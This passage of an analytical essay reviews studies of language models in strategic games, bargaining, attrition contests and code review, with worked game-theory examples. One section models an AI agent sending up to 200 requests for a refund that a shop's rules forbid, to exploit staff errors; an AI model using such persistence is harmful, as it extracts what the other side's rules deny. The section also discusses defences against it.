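The programs for people and for Gemini 2.5 Pro both have a table of 27 values, one for each of the three moves in each of the nine situations the last round can produce. Both programs also predict the bot's next move, favour the move that would beat it, and tend somewhat to repeat their own last move.

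The programs differ in how they forecast the bot's moves. The human program keeps three counts, of how often the bot has played rock, paper and scissors. The Gemini program keeps nine, of how often each move has followed each of the three moves. Against a bot that cycles through rock, paper and scissors, the three counts stay equal and don't help predict the bot's next move, but the nine counts reveal the cycle within a few rounds. GPT-5.1's program keeps 27 counts because it looks back two moves.

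The Gemini program also calculates what the moves it did not play would have earned and updates their values. The human program updates only the value of the move it played, so it needs at least 27 rounds to update every entry in its table, while the Gemini program can do so in nine.

Wang and colleagues attribute the stronger models' success to their larger forecasting tables. This cannot fully explain the results against the bots that react to wins, losses and ties, because those bots' next moves depend on both players' last moves, and the forecasting tables contain only the bot's moves. The table of values contains both players' moves, so the models' faster updating may matter more against these bots. No table in any of the programs combines the last result with the bot's two previous moves, which is consistent with everyone's failure against the hardest bot.

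The stronger models use more of the record of play, but these results do not show that they reason through more layers of "what do they think I will do". In level-k terms, all the programs, including the human one, are level-1, because each responds to its opponent as if the opponent were not modelling it in return.

The models also had a better record to use, because each prompt listed every earlier round, while people saw only the latest result and had to remember the rest. But people knew that the bot's strategy was fixed, which the models' prompt did not mention. Giving people a written list of past moves would show how much of the gap comes from memory. The human program also describes an average player, and the researchers expect that experts would track more.

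A model that finds patterns in other players' moves may still follow patterns in its own. *The Illusion of Randomness* reports that 20 models correctly named equal odds as the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors but did not play that way. Even when the options had no meaning, o1 favoured the first one listed and DeepSeek-V3 the middle one. Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, similarly found that models use heuristics that people also use, but apply them more rigidly. An opponent who knows the heuristic could exploit that rigidity.

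### Contributions that do not fall

Public goods games test whether players keep cooperating when each would gain by leaving the contributing to others. In the version that Teo gave to language models, four players each receive 20 tokens in each of ten rounds and decide how many to put into a common pot. Each token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to every player, so a player who contributes one token loses 0.6 on balance, while the group as a whole receives 1.6. Each player ends the round with 32 tokens if everyone contributes everything and 20 if nobody contributes. A player who keeps everything while the other three give everything ends with 44.

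People typically start by giving about half of their tokens and then give less and less. In the Swiss data from 96 people that Teo used for comparison, contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round, or about 8 tokens over the game.

Teo tested Qwen 2.5 models at six sizes, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, with and without post-training. He also used five temperatures, two levels of numerical compression and three ways of framing the game, for 360 settings in total. At every size, average contributions rose slightly, by 0.13 to 0.24 tokens a round. Contributions fell in a few settings, all with the 3-billion-parameter model and a competitive framing, but never as steeply as people's do. Post-training had the largest effect on the opening contribution, which it raised.

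The larger models did respond to what others gave. In a separate test, Teo told a model the other players' average contribution and asked how much it would contribute. When that average rose by 10 tokens, the 32-billion-parameter model gave about 5 to 7 more, within the usual range for people who cooperate when others do. The 1.5-billion-parameter model gave only 1 to 2 more.

He concludes that the models know how to respond to others but do not update their play from round to round. Another explanation is possible. Suppose three players each give what the others gave on average in the previous round, and a fourth never gives anything. If the three start at 10 tokens, they give 6.7 in the second round, 4.4 in the third and 3.0 in the fourth. If all four players follow the matching rule and start at 10, they stay at 10. No player changes their rule in either group, but contributions fall in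 the group with a free-rider.

Human groups usually include different types of players, while each of Teo's groups consisted of copies of one model with the same settings. The models' steady contributions may therefore come from a lack of variety rather than a failure to learn. Putting one bot that never contributes into a group with three copies of a model would help distinguish between these explanations.

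In Teo's data, language models varied less than people. No single setting came close to the human distribution of contributions. On a measure of relative spread, people scored 0.200 and a typical single setting scored 0.109. Pooling agents with different settings raised the score to 0.179. In the beauty contest, the largest model guessed 44.44 at every temperature.

*Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) reports that models can reproduce human cooperation. Even models that do so may lack the mix of cooperators and free-riders that drives human contributions down.

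In a known last round, a player has nothing to gain from keeping the others' goodwill, whoever they are, and people usually give somewhat less. The 32-billion-parameter model gave its usual amount at every temperature but one, and Teo treats the exception as noise. The difference between copies and mixed groups cannot explain this result, since the incentive in the last round is the same in both. The model did give 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end. Teo suggests that it recognises what general type of game it is playing and that long relationships call for cooperation, but does not work out what follows from being in a particular round.

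### Defection in the last round

Other models do defect at the end. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers in 38 games, including the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player nothing. Defecting therefore earns more in a single round, whatever the other player does.

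The prompts stated that there would be ten rounds. Game theorists solve such games by backward induction, reasoning from the last round to the first. Both players should defect in round ten because their choices cannot affect any later round. Since nothing they do in round nine can change that, they should defect there too, and so on back to round one. People do not defect in every round, but they cooperate only 10 to 20 percent of the time in the last one.

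Across several cooperation games, including public goods games, the models behaved in three ways. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87 percent of the time in round one and more than 54 percent through round nine, then never in round ten. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated nearly 100 percent of the time at the start and still 57 percent in round ten. GPT-5 Nano cooperated less than 3 percent of the time in every round.

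Gemini 3's pattern works well against an opponent that retaliates. Tit-for-tat, for example, starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's previous move. Against it, cooperating in all ten rounds earns 30 points, defecting only in the last round earns 32, and defecting in the last two earns 30. Gemini 3 therefore played as if it had taken into account that the opponent can't retaliate after the last round. It did not follow full backward induction, which would have meant defecting from the start.

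Affonso suggests that Claude may value cooperation for its own sake or may simply not apply backward induction to these choices. A calculation from his figures shows that the last round may not have affected Claude at all. Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8 percent of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5 percent after its opponent had defected. At these rates, it would cooperate 57 percent of the time in round ten if about 59 percent of its opponents had cooperated in round nine. Its decline from nearly 100 percent could therefore be entirely a response to opponents that defected, such as a bot that always defects.

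Teo attributes the difference between his results and Affonso's to model size. Affonso's leading models are more capable than a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, so backward induction may appear only in stronger models. But Teo describes Affonso's models as if they all defected in the last round. Opus 4.6 is also far more capable than Qwen 2.5, yet it may have ignored the last round much as Qwen did. A model may need to be capable to recognize that defecting at the end gives a higher payoff, but whether it then defects seems to depend on how its developer trained it.

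The experiments also used different opponents. Teo's models played copies of themselves, while Affonso's played fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat and, in many cases, other models. Running Gemini 3 and Claude in Teo's game, and Qwen against tit-for-tat, would show how much the choice of opponent affects the results.

A model's cooperativeness can change greatly from one experiment to another. *Corrupted by Reasoning* describes a public goods game with the same return to the group as Teo's. Models that do not reason in writing, such as Llama 3.3 70B, consistently cooperated in this game, while reasoning models became free-riders. In Affonso's games, the same Llama model cooperated only 14 percent of the time after its opponent cooperated and 22 percent after its opponent defected. It would be risky to call this model cooperative or uncooperative without describing the game.

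Affonso's models did not all face the same opponents, so comparisons between them need similar care. Sixteen mostly cheaper models played one another and the fixed strategies, with five repetitions of each pairing, while nine leading models played only the fixed strategies, once each. Affonso suggests that cooperation grows with capability, because the larger Claude models cooperated 69 to 72 percent of the time and the smaller Haiku models only 39 to 40 percent. But the Haiku models also faced other language models, so part of this gap may come from their opponents. The paper's trial counts are also inconsistent, since the two groups' trials add up to nearly 58,000 but the stated total is 51,906.

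The largest differences are too big for such problems to explain. After an opponent cooperated, GPT-5 Nano cooperated 2 percent of the time and Opus 4.6 cooperated 93 percent. Gemini 3 Flash cooperated 84 percent of the time after cooperation but only 0.3 percent after defection, so a single accidental defection could permanently end its cooperation.

By contrast, the 25 models were similar in coordination games and on measures of strategic depth. Wang and colleagues also found that the programs for the two Gemini models and GPT-5.1 each predicted the other two models' rock-paper-scissors moves almost as well as those of their own model, while the program for humans predicted the models poorly. Models from different developers therefore share some skills but differ greatly in their willingness to cooperate, so much of the variety among AI agents depends on how many different models are in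 use.

### Learning when there is no opponent

Experiments can also test whether the same differences appear when there is no opponent. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, compared five models with 360 people, most of them young students, on three standard psychological tasks. Each person did one task. The models were GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1.

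In one task, players draw 80 cards from four decks. Two decks pay more at first but carry large penalties that make them worse over time, which players can learn only by drawing. All five models did better than people, and four came close to standard algorithms for this kind of problem. They also chose more consistently.

By the last ten rounds, most players had settled on the two good decks, which are equally profitable. People as a group split their choices evenly between the two, while each model preferred one. Li and colleagues interpret this as the models being more sensitive to how often penalties occur. However, three models preferred the deck with rarer penalties and two preferred the other. The 120 people could also have had individual preferences as strong as the models' that averaged out to an even split.

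In another task, players see ten red and blue boxes, one of which hides a coin. They guess the colour of the box with the coin and bet between 5 and 95 percent of their current score. The models almost always picked the more common colour. People made more mistakes, but they bet cautiously when the colours were nearly balanced and raised their bets as the odds improved. Most models changed their bets much less. DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini bet around 90 percent of their score whatever the odds and earned the highest totals.

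Betting as much as possible is optimal only if the goal is to maximize the average score. With six red boxes and four blue ones, a bet of 95 percent on red multiplies the score by 1.95 with a probability of 60 percent and by 0.05 with a probability of 40 percent, so the average score rises by 19 percent. After two such bets, however, 64 percent of players will have lost more than nine-tenths of their score. An agent that bets this way would suit a principal who spreads money over many separate bets, but it could ruin one who has only a single budget. The people's cautious betting was sensible for such a principal.

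In the last task, players match cards by colour, shape or number. They have to discover the rule from feedback, and it changes without warning after eight correct matches in a row. DeepSeek-R1 made about as many correct matches as people, and four other models made more. Those four made most of their mistakes by sticking to an old rule, while people made more random ones.

Even a perfect player has to make a mistake by following the old rule to discover that the rule has changed, so such mistakes don't by themselves show rigidity. The player then has two other rules to choose from and picks the wrong one half the time. Perfect play therefore produces about two mistakes from following the old rule for every mistake of another kind. The models' errors looked different from people's partly because the models made fewer careless ones.

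As in rock-paper-scissors, the models' prompts listed all their earlier choices and results, and this complete record may again partly explain why they learned better. But the experiments show that an AI agent with such a record can learn quickly from feedback during a task, even though its weights stay fixed. Teo's steady contributions are therefore not evidence that language models in general cannot learn within a game.

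### Preferences, beliefs and nudges

A biased choice can come from wrong beliefs about what will happen or from inconsistent preferences. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, separated the two by giving classic psychology questions to 12 models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families.

In one of two separate questions that test preferences, a person who has just received $1,000 chooses between a certain $500 more and an even chance of another $1,000. Most people take the certain gain. In the other, a person who has just received $2,000 chooses between a certain loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000. Most people gamble. Both questions offer the same final amounts, either a certain $1,500 or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Because only the description differs, taking the certain amount in one question and gambling in the other violates expected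 utility theory.

More advanced models gave more human-like answers to questions about preferences. Claude 2 agreed with the human majority on one of six questions, Claude 3 Haiku on three and the larger Claude 3 Opus on four. On questions about beliefs, however, more advanced models gave more rational answers. Gemini 1.0 Pro gave the rational answer to two of ten, Gemini 1.5 Flash to five and the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro to all ten.

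There were few questions, and many are famous enough that the models could have seen both the correct and the usual human answers in training. Two newer tasks support the pattern better. In one, models forecast a series of numbers that drifts back toward its average. If the series keeps half of its distance from the average each period, a value 10 above average should be followed by a value about 5 above. Someone who expects 8 overestimates how long changes last. The smaller models made this mistake, as people do, while the larger ones were close to correct. In the other task, larger models resembled people in letting the look of a stock's price chart influence how much they invested. Smaller models did this less.

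Bini and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at finding statistical truths, while training on human feedback teaches models human preferences. They did not test either explanation. Both would fit Affonso's finding that models are alike in strategic skill but differ in cooperation. Many questions about beliefs have a correct answer that all developers can aim for, but developers may train models to give different answers about how far to trust a stranger, since that question has no correct answer.

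Telling a model to think like a rational investor who maximises expected utility made its answers only modestly more rational. Such instructions may also be unreliable in games. *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* studied more than 200,000 decisions by seven leading models and found that the same instruction to be rational moved some model families in opposite directions.

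Models can also respond more than people do to nudges (Cherep and colleagues, 2025, *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*). A nudge changes how a choice is presented without changing the options, for example by preselecting one as the default. In a negotiation or a market, this sensitivity would give the other side a reason to work on the layout of an offer as well as its terms.

### How the differences change as models improve

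Model size and version affect each difference between models and people differently. In rock-paper-scissors, the gap has reversed. In a 2024 study by Fan and colleagues, cited by Wang and colleagues, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 did no better than chance over ten rounds, and GPT-4 did worse than people. By late 2025, three of the four models that Wang and colleagues tested did better than people. The two studies used games of different lengths, but length is unlikely to explain such a large change.

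Conditional cooperation became more human-like with size in the Qwen models, and only the largest matched others' contributions about as closely as people do. Larger models also varied slightly more in their opening contributions, but no size reproduced the mixture seen among people.

Newer models are not consistently more or less willing to cooperate. Affonso found that cooperation fell among OpenAI's smaller models, from 50 percent for GPT-4o Mini to 6 percent for GPT-5 Mini and 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. These models all faced the same kinds of opponents, so the comparisons are fairer than the one between Claude's smaller and larger models. People cooperate about 37 percent of the time in a prisoner's dilemma played once, though repeated play may change that figure.

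Affonso's figures show that defection would rise from 50 to 94 percent if a firm replaced GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini. That is less than double, although he writes that the new model would defect 33 times as often. The increase would still be enough to break down a supplier relationship based on goodwill.

Newer models have replaced all of those in these experiments, but some results are more dated than others. Affonso's benchmark is the most recent and includes models from early 2026, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Li and colleagues used models from 2024 and early 2025. Bini and colleagues relied mainly on the GPT-4 and Claude 3 generation, so their finding that preferences become more human-like with capability may not hold for models trained to reason in writing. Teo's Qwen 2.5 models were already old and small when he tested them, and current agents may defect in the last round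 even though those models did not. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, found that models did well in self-interested games but poorly in games that require coordination, and that weakness should also be retested in current models.

The models' advantage in finding patterns is more likely to persist, because it has grown as models have become more capable and because a written record of past moves is easy to supply. There is no similar basis for predicting whether the next version of a model will cooperate more or less than the last.

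## What an opponent that does not tire changes in bargaining and contests of endurance

An AI agent can go on negotiating long after a person has to eat, sleep or go home. Whether this helps its principal depends on how delay affects the other side. In bargaining, the advantage goes to the side that loses less by waiting for the next offer, and in a standoff, to the side that can stay longest. When one side keeps repeating a request, its advantage comes from how little effort each new attempt takes.

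Tiredness may matter little in a negotiation that fits into a working day, since the best-controlled study of nurses found little or no change in their judgement over a shift. It is safer to assume only that people eventually have to stop.

### Patience in bargaining

In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, Rubinstein (1982) studied two players who take turns proposing how to divide a pie. A player who rejects an offer makes the next one. Delay makes the pie worth less to both players. Each player's discount factor is the share of a payoff's value that remains after a delay of one round, so a player with a discount factor of 0.90 loses a tenth of the value each round, and a player with 0.99 loses a hundredth.

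Let d1 be the first proposer's discount factor and d2 the other player's. Suppose the first proposer keeps a share x whenever it makes the offer, and the other player keeps y when the roles are reversed. The other player can always refuse and keep y one round later, which is worth d2 × y today. The first proposer therefore has to offer exactly that much and keeps the rest, so x = 1 − d2 × y. By the same reasoning, y = 1 − d1 × x. Combining the two equations gives

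first proposer's share = (1 − d2) ÷ (1 − d1 × d2)

If both discount factors are 0.90, the first proposer gets 53 percent. If an AI agent with a discount factor of 0.99 makes the first offer to a person with 0.90, the agent gets 92 percent. Going first hardly helps the person, who then gets 9 percent instead of 8.

In this equilibrium, the players agree on the first offer. The patient side never has to wait, so it profits from its patience only if the other side knows about it. The split also depends on the ratio of the two sides' losses from delay, and hardly at all on their size. If the person lost only 0.1 percent per round and the AI agent 0.01 percent, the agent would still get 91 percent. Real bargainers may ignore losses that small, which is a reason to distrust such lopsided predictions.

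This formula may also be wrong for tiredness, because another hour of talks is about as exhausting when €1,000 is at stake as when €1 million is. Rubinstein also analysed a version in which each round costs each player a fixed amount. If the player with the lower cost proposes first, it gets the whole pie, however small the difference in costs. If the player with the higher cost proposes first, it gets only an amount equal to its opponent's cost for one round. Real contracts are unlikely to be this extreme, but the two versions show how much the outcome depends on the form of the cost.

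### Whose patience counts

Giving the AI agent a discount factor of 0.99 assumes that its principal loses little by waiting. Delay doesn't harm the agent, but it does harm a factory that will soon run out of valves. If the factory's discount factor is 0.85 and the human seller's is 0.90, the factory's agent gets only 43 percent of the surplus when it makes the first offer, even though it never tires. The principal also pays for computation and for the staff who supervise the agent.

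Human negotiators usually act for a principal too, and an agent that doesn't tire can help most in these cases. Suppose two firms both have a discount factor of 0.99, but one sends a negotiator who wants to go home and bargains as if it were 0.90. When that negotiator makes the first offer, the firm gets 9 percent of the surplus. An AI agent that bargained with the firm's own patience would get 50 percent. The firm gains because the agent removes a conflict of interest between the firm and its negotiator, even though the firm is no more patient than its rival. The firm could also reduce that conflict by sending a second negotiator to take over.

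Extra patience can leave the split unpredictable. In *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, Busch and Wen (1995) let the players' payoffs during a disagreement depend on what they do in the meantime, as when a union decides each week whether to strike. If the players are patient enough, there can be many equilibria, including some with costly delays, even though both players are fully rational and fully informed. An analyst who knows only that one side is an AI agent with a patient principal cannot tell which equilibrium the players will reach.

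### Waiting for the other side to quit

In a war of attrition, each side takes losses for as long as it stays in the contest, and whoever stays longer wins the prize. Unlike in bargaining, nobody makes offers. Two firms losing money in a market that can support only one are in this position, and so are two groups that each wait for the other to give up a disputed site.

Suppose the prize is worth €100,000 to each side. Waiting costs the person €10,000 a day and the AI agent's principal €1,000 a day. In one equilibrium, each side is unsure when the other will quit and is indifferent between quitting now and waiting a little longer. For the person to be indifferent, the chance that the AI agent quits, multiplied by the prize, must equal the cost of waiting. The agent must therefore quit at a rate of 10 percent a day, because 0.10 × €100,000 = €10,000. By the same calculation, the person quits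 at a rate of only 1 percent a day. In general,

a side's quitting rate = the other side's cost of waiting ÷ the other side's prize

The AI agent's lower cost of waiting does not help it. The agent quits first in about 91 percent of such contests (10 ÷ 11), which last nine days on average. Neither side gains anything on average, because the expected cost of waiting equals the expected prize. The agent usually quits first because each side must be indifferent between waiting and quitting. Waiting costs the agent's principal so little that even a slim chance of the person quitting makes it worthwhile, so the agent stays indifferent only if the person rarely quits.

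People may not behave this way, and the same contest has other equilibria. In one, the AI agent never quits, so the person leaves at once, and in another the roles are reversed. A lower cost of waiting does not determine which equilibrium they reach.

The analysis changes if the person must stop by a known date. Suppose both sides know that the person has to fly home after day 10 and that the AI agent can stay longer. On day 10, the agent will certainly wait, because one more day costs €1,000 and wins €100,000. If the person stays for day 10, they pay €10,000 for nothing, so they would rather leave after day 9. But then the agent will certainly wait on day 9 as well, so staying that day is pointless too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier day, so the person quits at once.

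The agent has the advantage here only because it can stay past the person's last day and the prize is worth more than a day of waiting. Its waiting costs don't have to be lower than the person's. If a day cost its principal €20,000, twice what it costs the person, the agent would still wait on day 10 to win €100,000, and the same reasoning would apply back to day 1. If the principal's budget ran out on day 5 and everyone knew it, the agent would quit at once instead of the person.

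*Exit* (Ghemawat and Nalebuff, 1985) uses this kind of reasoning to work out which firm leaves a shrinking industry first. If two firms have the same unit costs but different market shares, the smaller one can stay profitable for longer as demand falls. The larger firm foresees this and leaves first. Large firms can outlast small ones if size lowers their costs enough, but the paper's numerical examples suggest that the cost advantage may have to be surprisingly big. Being able to pay for more AI agents therefore doesn't guarantee that a large company will win a contest of endurance.

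The person quits at once only if certain facts are common knowledge, meaning that both sides know them, know that the other knows them, and so on:

- The person has to stop by a certain date, and no colleague can take over.
- The AI agent can continue past that date, and its principal has no earlier deadline or spending limit.
- The prize is worth more to the principal than the cost of another day.
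- Both sides reason backward from the last day and act on the result.

Even modest doubt about these facts can keep the person in the contest. In the example, the person should expect to gain by staying another day if the chance that the agent quits that day is above 10 percent, which is the person's daily cost divided by the prize. The person might suspect that the agent has instructions to settle, that post-training has made it agreeable, or that its performance will decline over a long run.

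*A Theory of Exit in Duopoly* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1986) studies firms that know their own costs but not their rival's. The longer a rival stays, the more likely it seems that its costs are low. Suppose a person thinks an anonymous opponent is equally likely to be an AI agent that never quits or another person who quits at a rate of 10 percent a day. After ten days, the chance that it is the AI agent has risen to 74 percent. The person may then quit, but only after both sides have spent days waiting. To win sooner, the AI agent's principal would have to prove at the start that the agent can stay, for example by showing that the computation is already paid for. An unverified claim would not be enough, because an opponent about to quit could say the same thing.

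### Asking again

Persistence can also help without any waiting, when an agent makes the same request many times. If a request succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of n tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose an AI agent asks a shop for a refund that the shop's rules do not allow, and staff grant such requests by mistake 2 percent of the time. The agent has an 18 percent chance of getting the refund within 10 tries and a 98 percent chance within 200. Few people would write 200 emails for a small refund, but an AI agent can easily do so. To keep the risk at 2 percent over 200 tries, the shop would need to reduce its error rate to about one in 10,000.

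The calculation is misleading if the tries are not independent. Suppose one clerk in ten grants such requests a fifth of the time and the others never do. A single request to a random clerk still succeeds 2 percent of the time. But if every request goes to the same clerk, the chance of at least one success is only 9 percent after ten tries and 10 percent after 200, because nine clerks in ten never say yes. If each request goes to a different clerk, the chance after 200 tries is again 98 percent. Persistence is therefore more useful against a large organisation whose staff don't share records than against one firm-minded person.

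Repeating a request can also change its chance of success. A clerk may give in to end the correspondence, or get annoyed and block the sender.

Automated refusal can remove most of the advantage, because the refusing side doesn't tire either. A rule that gives every repeated request the same answer as the first keeps the chance of success at 2 percent, however often the agent asks. A language model that answers each email in a fresh context may do much worse, because each email gets a new random draw. Limiting the number of tries then helps. With three independent tries at 2 percent each, the chance of at least one success is about 6 percent.

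### How language models bargain in experiments

An AI agent gains from a principal's patience only if it holds out for better terms, and in experiments many language models concede more than they need to. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller took turns making offers on a quantity and a total payment for up to ten rounds, and only the buyer knew whether demand for the product was high or low. In the main experiments, the prompt told each agent its own discount factor and the other's, and both earned less from later agreements.

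The models reached agreement in 98.9 percent of the main negotiations between copies of the same model, after an average of 2.98 rounds, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical equilibrium. Their contracts captured 95 percent of the possible joint profit before discounting. With the stated discount factors, the extra rounds reduced this to 66 percent, compared with 96 percent in the equilibrium.

The side with more patience did get more, but much less than in theory.

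| Buyer's and seller's discount factors | Buyer's share in equilibrium | Copies of the same model | Leading models from different developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 and 0.9 | 13% | 40% | 46% |
| 0.9 and 0.4 | 91% | 71% | 81% |

Moving from the first row to the second should raise the buyer's share by 78 points. The share rose by 31 points when copies of the same model bargained with each other and by about 35 when different models did. All nine models pulled the split toward equal shares, so a patient agent left much of its advantage unused.

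Liang and Xu report that patience, as set by the stated discount factors, accounts for 90 percent of the explained variation in how the agents divided the profit. But all the factors in the analysis together explain only about 15 percent of the variation, so patience accounts for about 14 percent of the total. Much of the rest reflects chance and differences between developers, which the analysis left out. When copies of the same model bargained, buyers got an average of 40 percent of the profit with OpenAI's models, 50 percent with Google's and 70 percent with Alibaba's Qwen models. Qwen3-Max sellers gave buyers running the same model 91 percent. A seller that gives away this much gains little from being able to wait.

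Some models gained by holding out. When GPT-5.2 sold to the smaller GPT-5-mini, the talks lasted 2.46 rounds on average and the seller earned $931. With the roles reversed, the talks averaged 2.03 rounds and GPT-5-mini earned $680. More capable models also agreed to fewer contracts that lost money for their principals. When copies of the same model bargained, the weakest models from the three developers agreed to contracts that lost money for one side in 19 percent of negotiations, while the strongest never did. When the strongest models bargained with one another, they agreed to such contracts in three of 1,440 negotiations, each time with Qwen3-Max as the seller.

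Liang and Xu also removed discounting, so that delay no longer reduced the value of a deal. Negotiations then lasted 4.02 rounds on average, up from 3.39 in otherwise similar negotiations where both discount factors were 0.9. The agents could have used all ten rounds without losing anything, but they usually settled well before that. Settling early can be reasonable, since a good offer may come early. Still, the result fits poorly with the idea that an AI agent will exhaust its opponent unless someone stops it.

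These experiments did not test stamina directly. The agents' patience was a number in a prompt that both sides knew, and it need not match how much the principal actually loses from delay. No people took part. Liang and Xu cite Kirshner and colleagues (2026), who found AI agents more inclined than people to reach agreement.

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 216 people with language models in the same trading game. Three players each started with ten chips of every colour. A green chip was worth $0.50 to everyone, but each player had private values for the other colours, between $0.10 and $1.00. The players took turns proposing trades, three times each. Groups of GPT-4o agents, Gemini 1.5 Pro agents and custom Bayesian programs then played from the same starting positions as the people.

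With three colours of chips, groups of people achieved 59 percent of the maximum possible joint gain and groups of GPT-4o agents achieved 62 percent. People tended to offer about as many chips as they asked for, while the language models often offered more, sometimes five chips for one. Many of the models' proposals would have gained them little or even lost them money, and other copies of the same model usually accepted them. The Bayesian programs asked for more than they gave and had many proposals rejected, but still achieved 74 to 80 percent of the maximum, depending on the number of colours.

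These figures are joint gains within groups of the same type, so they don't show that hard bargaining beats conceding. The Bayesian programs never bargained with people or language models. They accepted any trade that left them even slightly better off, so a greedy proposal could succeed with the right partner. Their approach might do worse against people, who often reject offers they consider unfair. The language models date from 2024, and the two newer ones that Qian and colleagues tried could not reliably propose valid trades. The study therefore supports the claim that bargaining styles can differ even when total gains are similar more strongly than the claim that current models concede too much.

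The share of negotiations that end in a deal is a poor guide to bargaining skill. In *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had each of 13 models negotiate prices with simulated opponents in the same 1,800 scenarios. The leading models almost always reached a deal when one was possible, but they differed in how much of the gain they kept. One type of opponent bargained hard and used pressure in its messages. Comparing a model's results against this opponent and against milder ones would show whether pressure makes the model concede more.

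Such a test would also help assess Vaccaro and Curhan's claim, in *Personality Engineering with AI Agents* (2026), that AI agents can stay warm toward a hostile opponent and start the next negotiation unaffected. They propose a research method and do not test the claim. The claim about the next negotiation holds when each negotiation gets a fresh context and no saved notes. Staying warm is a matter of tone, and an agent can remain friendly while making one concession after another. Gemma 3 12B gave contrary advice far too much weight in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, so a hostile opponent might sway some models by repeatedly insisting that they are wrong.

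AI agents also lack the sense of urgency that makes people compromise when time is short. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had copies of GPT-5.1 negotiate a job offer with a limit of four to six minutes. Each message used up the time it would take to speak it at 150 words a minute. The agents reached a deal 4 percent of the time when they learned the limit only at the start, and 32 percent of the time when each message also showed the remaining time.

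The model could bargain quickly: with a limit of five messages and no clock, 99 percent of its negotiations ended in a deal. In the timed version without reminders, the agents exchanged 6.7 messages on average, so they usually had enough turns but did not settle in time. Repeatedly telling them to act with urgency worked even better than the countdown, although it gave them no information about the time left. The problem was partly that the agents did not act on the deadline, even when they could see it approaching.

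Results varied between models. GPT-4.1 reached a deal 45 percent of the time without reminders and 72 percent with them, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never reached one, with or without them. Sehgal and colleagues had no human comparison group, but they cite earlier studies in which people conceded more as a deadline approached. If a person knows that an AI agent won't react to the deadline, the person may give in first, which benefits the agent's principal. If neither side gives in, both lose the deal. Nobody has tested which happens more often.

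### People who review AI output

Much of the strain that AI agents put on people comes from agents that work for them, not from agents that oppose them. Programmers, for example, submit changes to shared code as pull requests, which colleagues normally review before the changes become part of the product. AI tools let programmers submit far more pull requests, but their colleagues have hardly any more time to review them.

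*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer said in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their merged pull requests. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the company labelled about 90 percent of new pull requests as AI-authored. Monthly pull requests had grown to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer had doubled.

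The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent. Because the total had tripled, this implies that about nine times as many pull requests went without human review. The share that received a written comment from a person fell from 39 to 21 percent, while the share approved without comment stayed at about half. The share that received an automated review rose from 19 to 84 percent, and these reviews took over part of the work.

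The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. A fixed limit on careful attention would produce this pattern even in fully rested people, so the fall in the share of reviews with comments does not show that reviewers were tired. Self-reports do suggest that fatigue plays a part. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers said that AI-assisted work increases the burden of review, which can lead to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews.

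Thinner review did not cause an obvious drop in quality at the company. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and programmers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these measures miss defects that nobody has noticed yet and code that will be hard to maintain. He and colleagues studied one company that was unusually enthusiastic about AI, so results may differ elsewhere.

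*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites data from the software firm Faros AI on more than 10,000 developers. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98 percent more pull requests, but their reviews took 91 percent longer and they had 9 percent more bugs. Faros AI sells tools for measuring software teams, and teams that adopt AI heavily may differ from others in other respects, so these figures are weaker evidence than a study that follows the same developers over time.

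A reviewer with a growing queue is in a similar position to the clerk with 200 refund requests. If each careless approval has a small chance of letting a serious fault through, the total risk grows with the number of these approvals, even when every author means well. Asking reviewers to concentrate harder does not give them more time. He and colleagues recommend planning review capacity alongside output, deciding in advance which changes can go through without human review, and keeping track of the code that people no longer read.

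## What different reactions to news change in disputes, cooperation and markets

Schubert and colleagues found that an early language model learned more from wins than from losses on the machines it chose, but a habit of repeating choices could explain part of that result. It is still unclear whether current models discount bad news, exaggerate it or give it the same weight as equally strong good news. Discounting bad news makes a lawsuit harder to settle if the news is about one's own chances, but it can keep a partnership going if the news is about the partner.

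### Disputes that both sides expect to win

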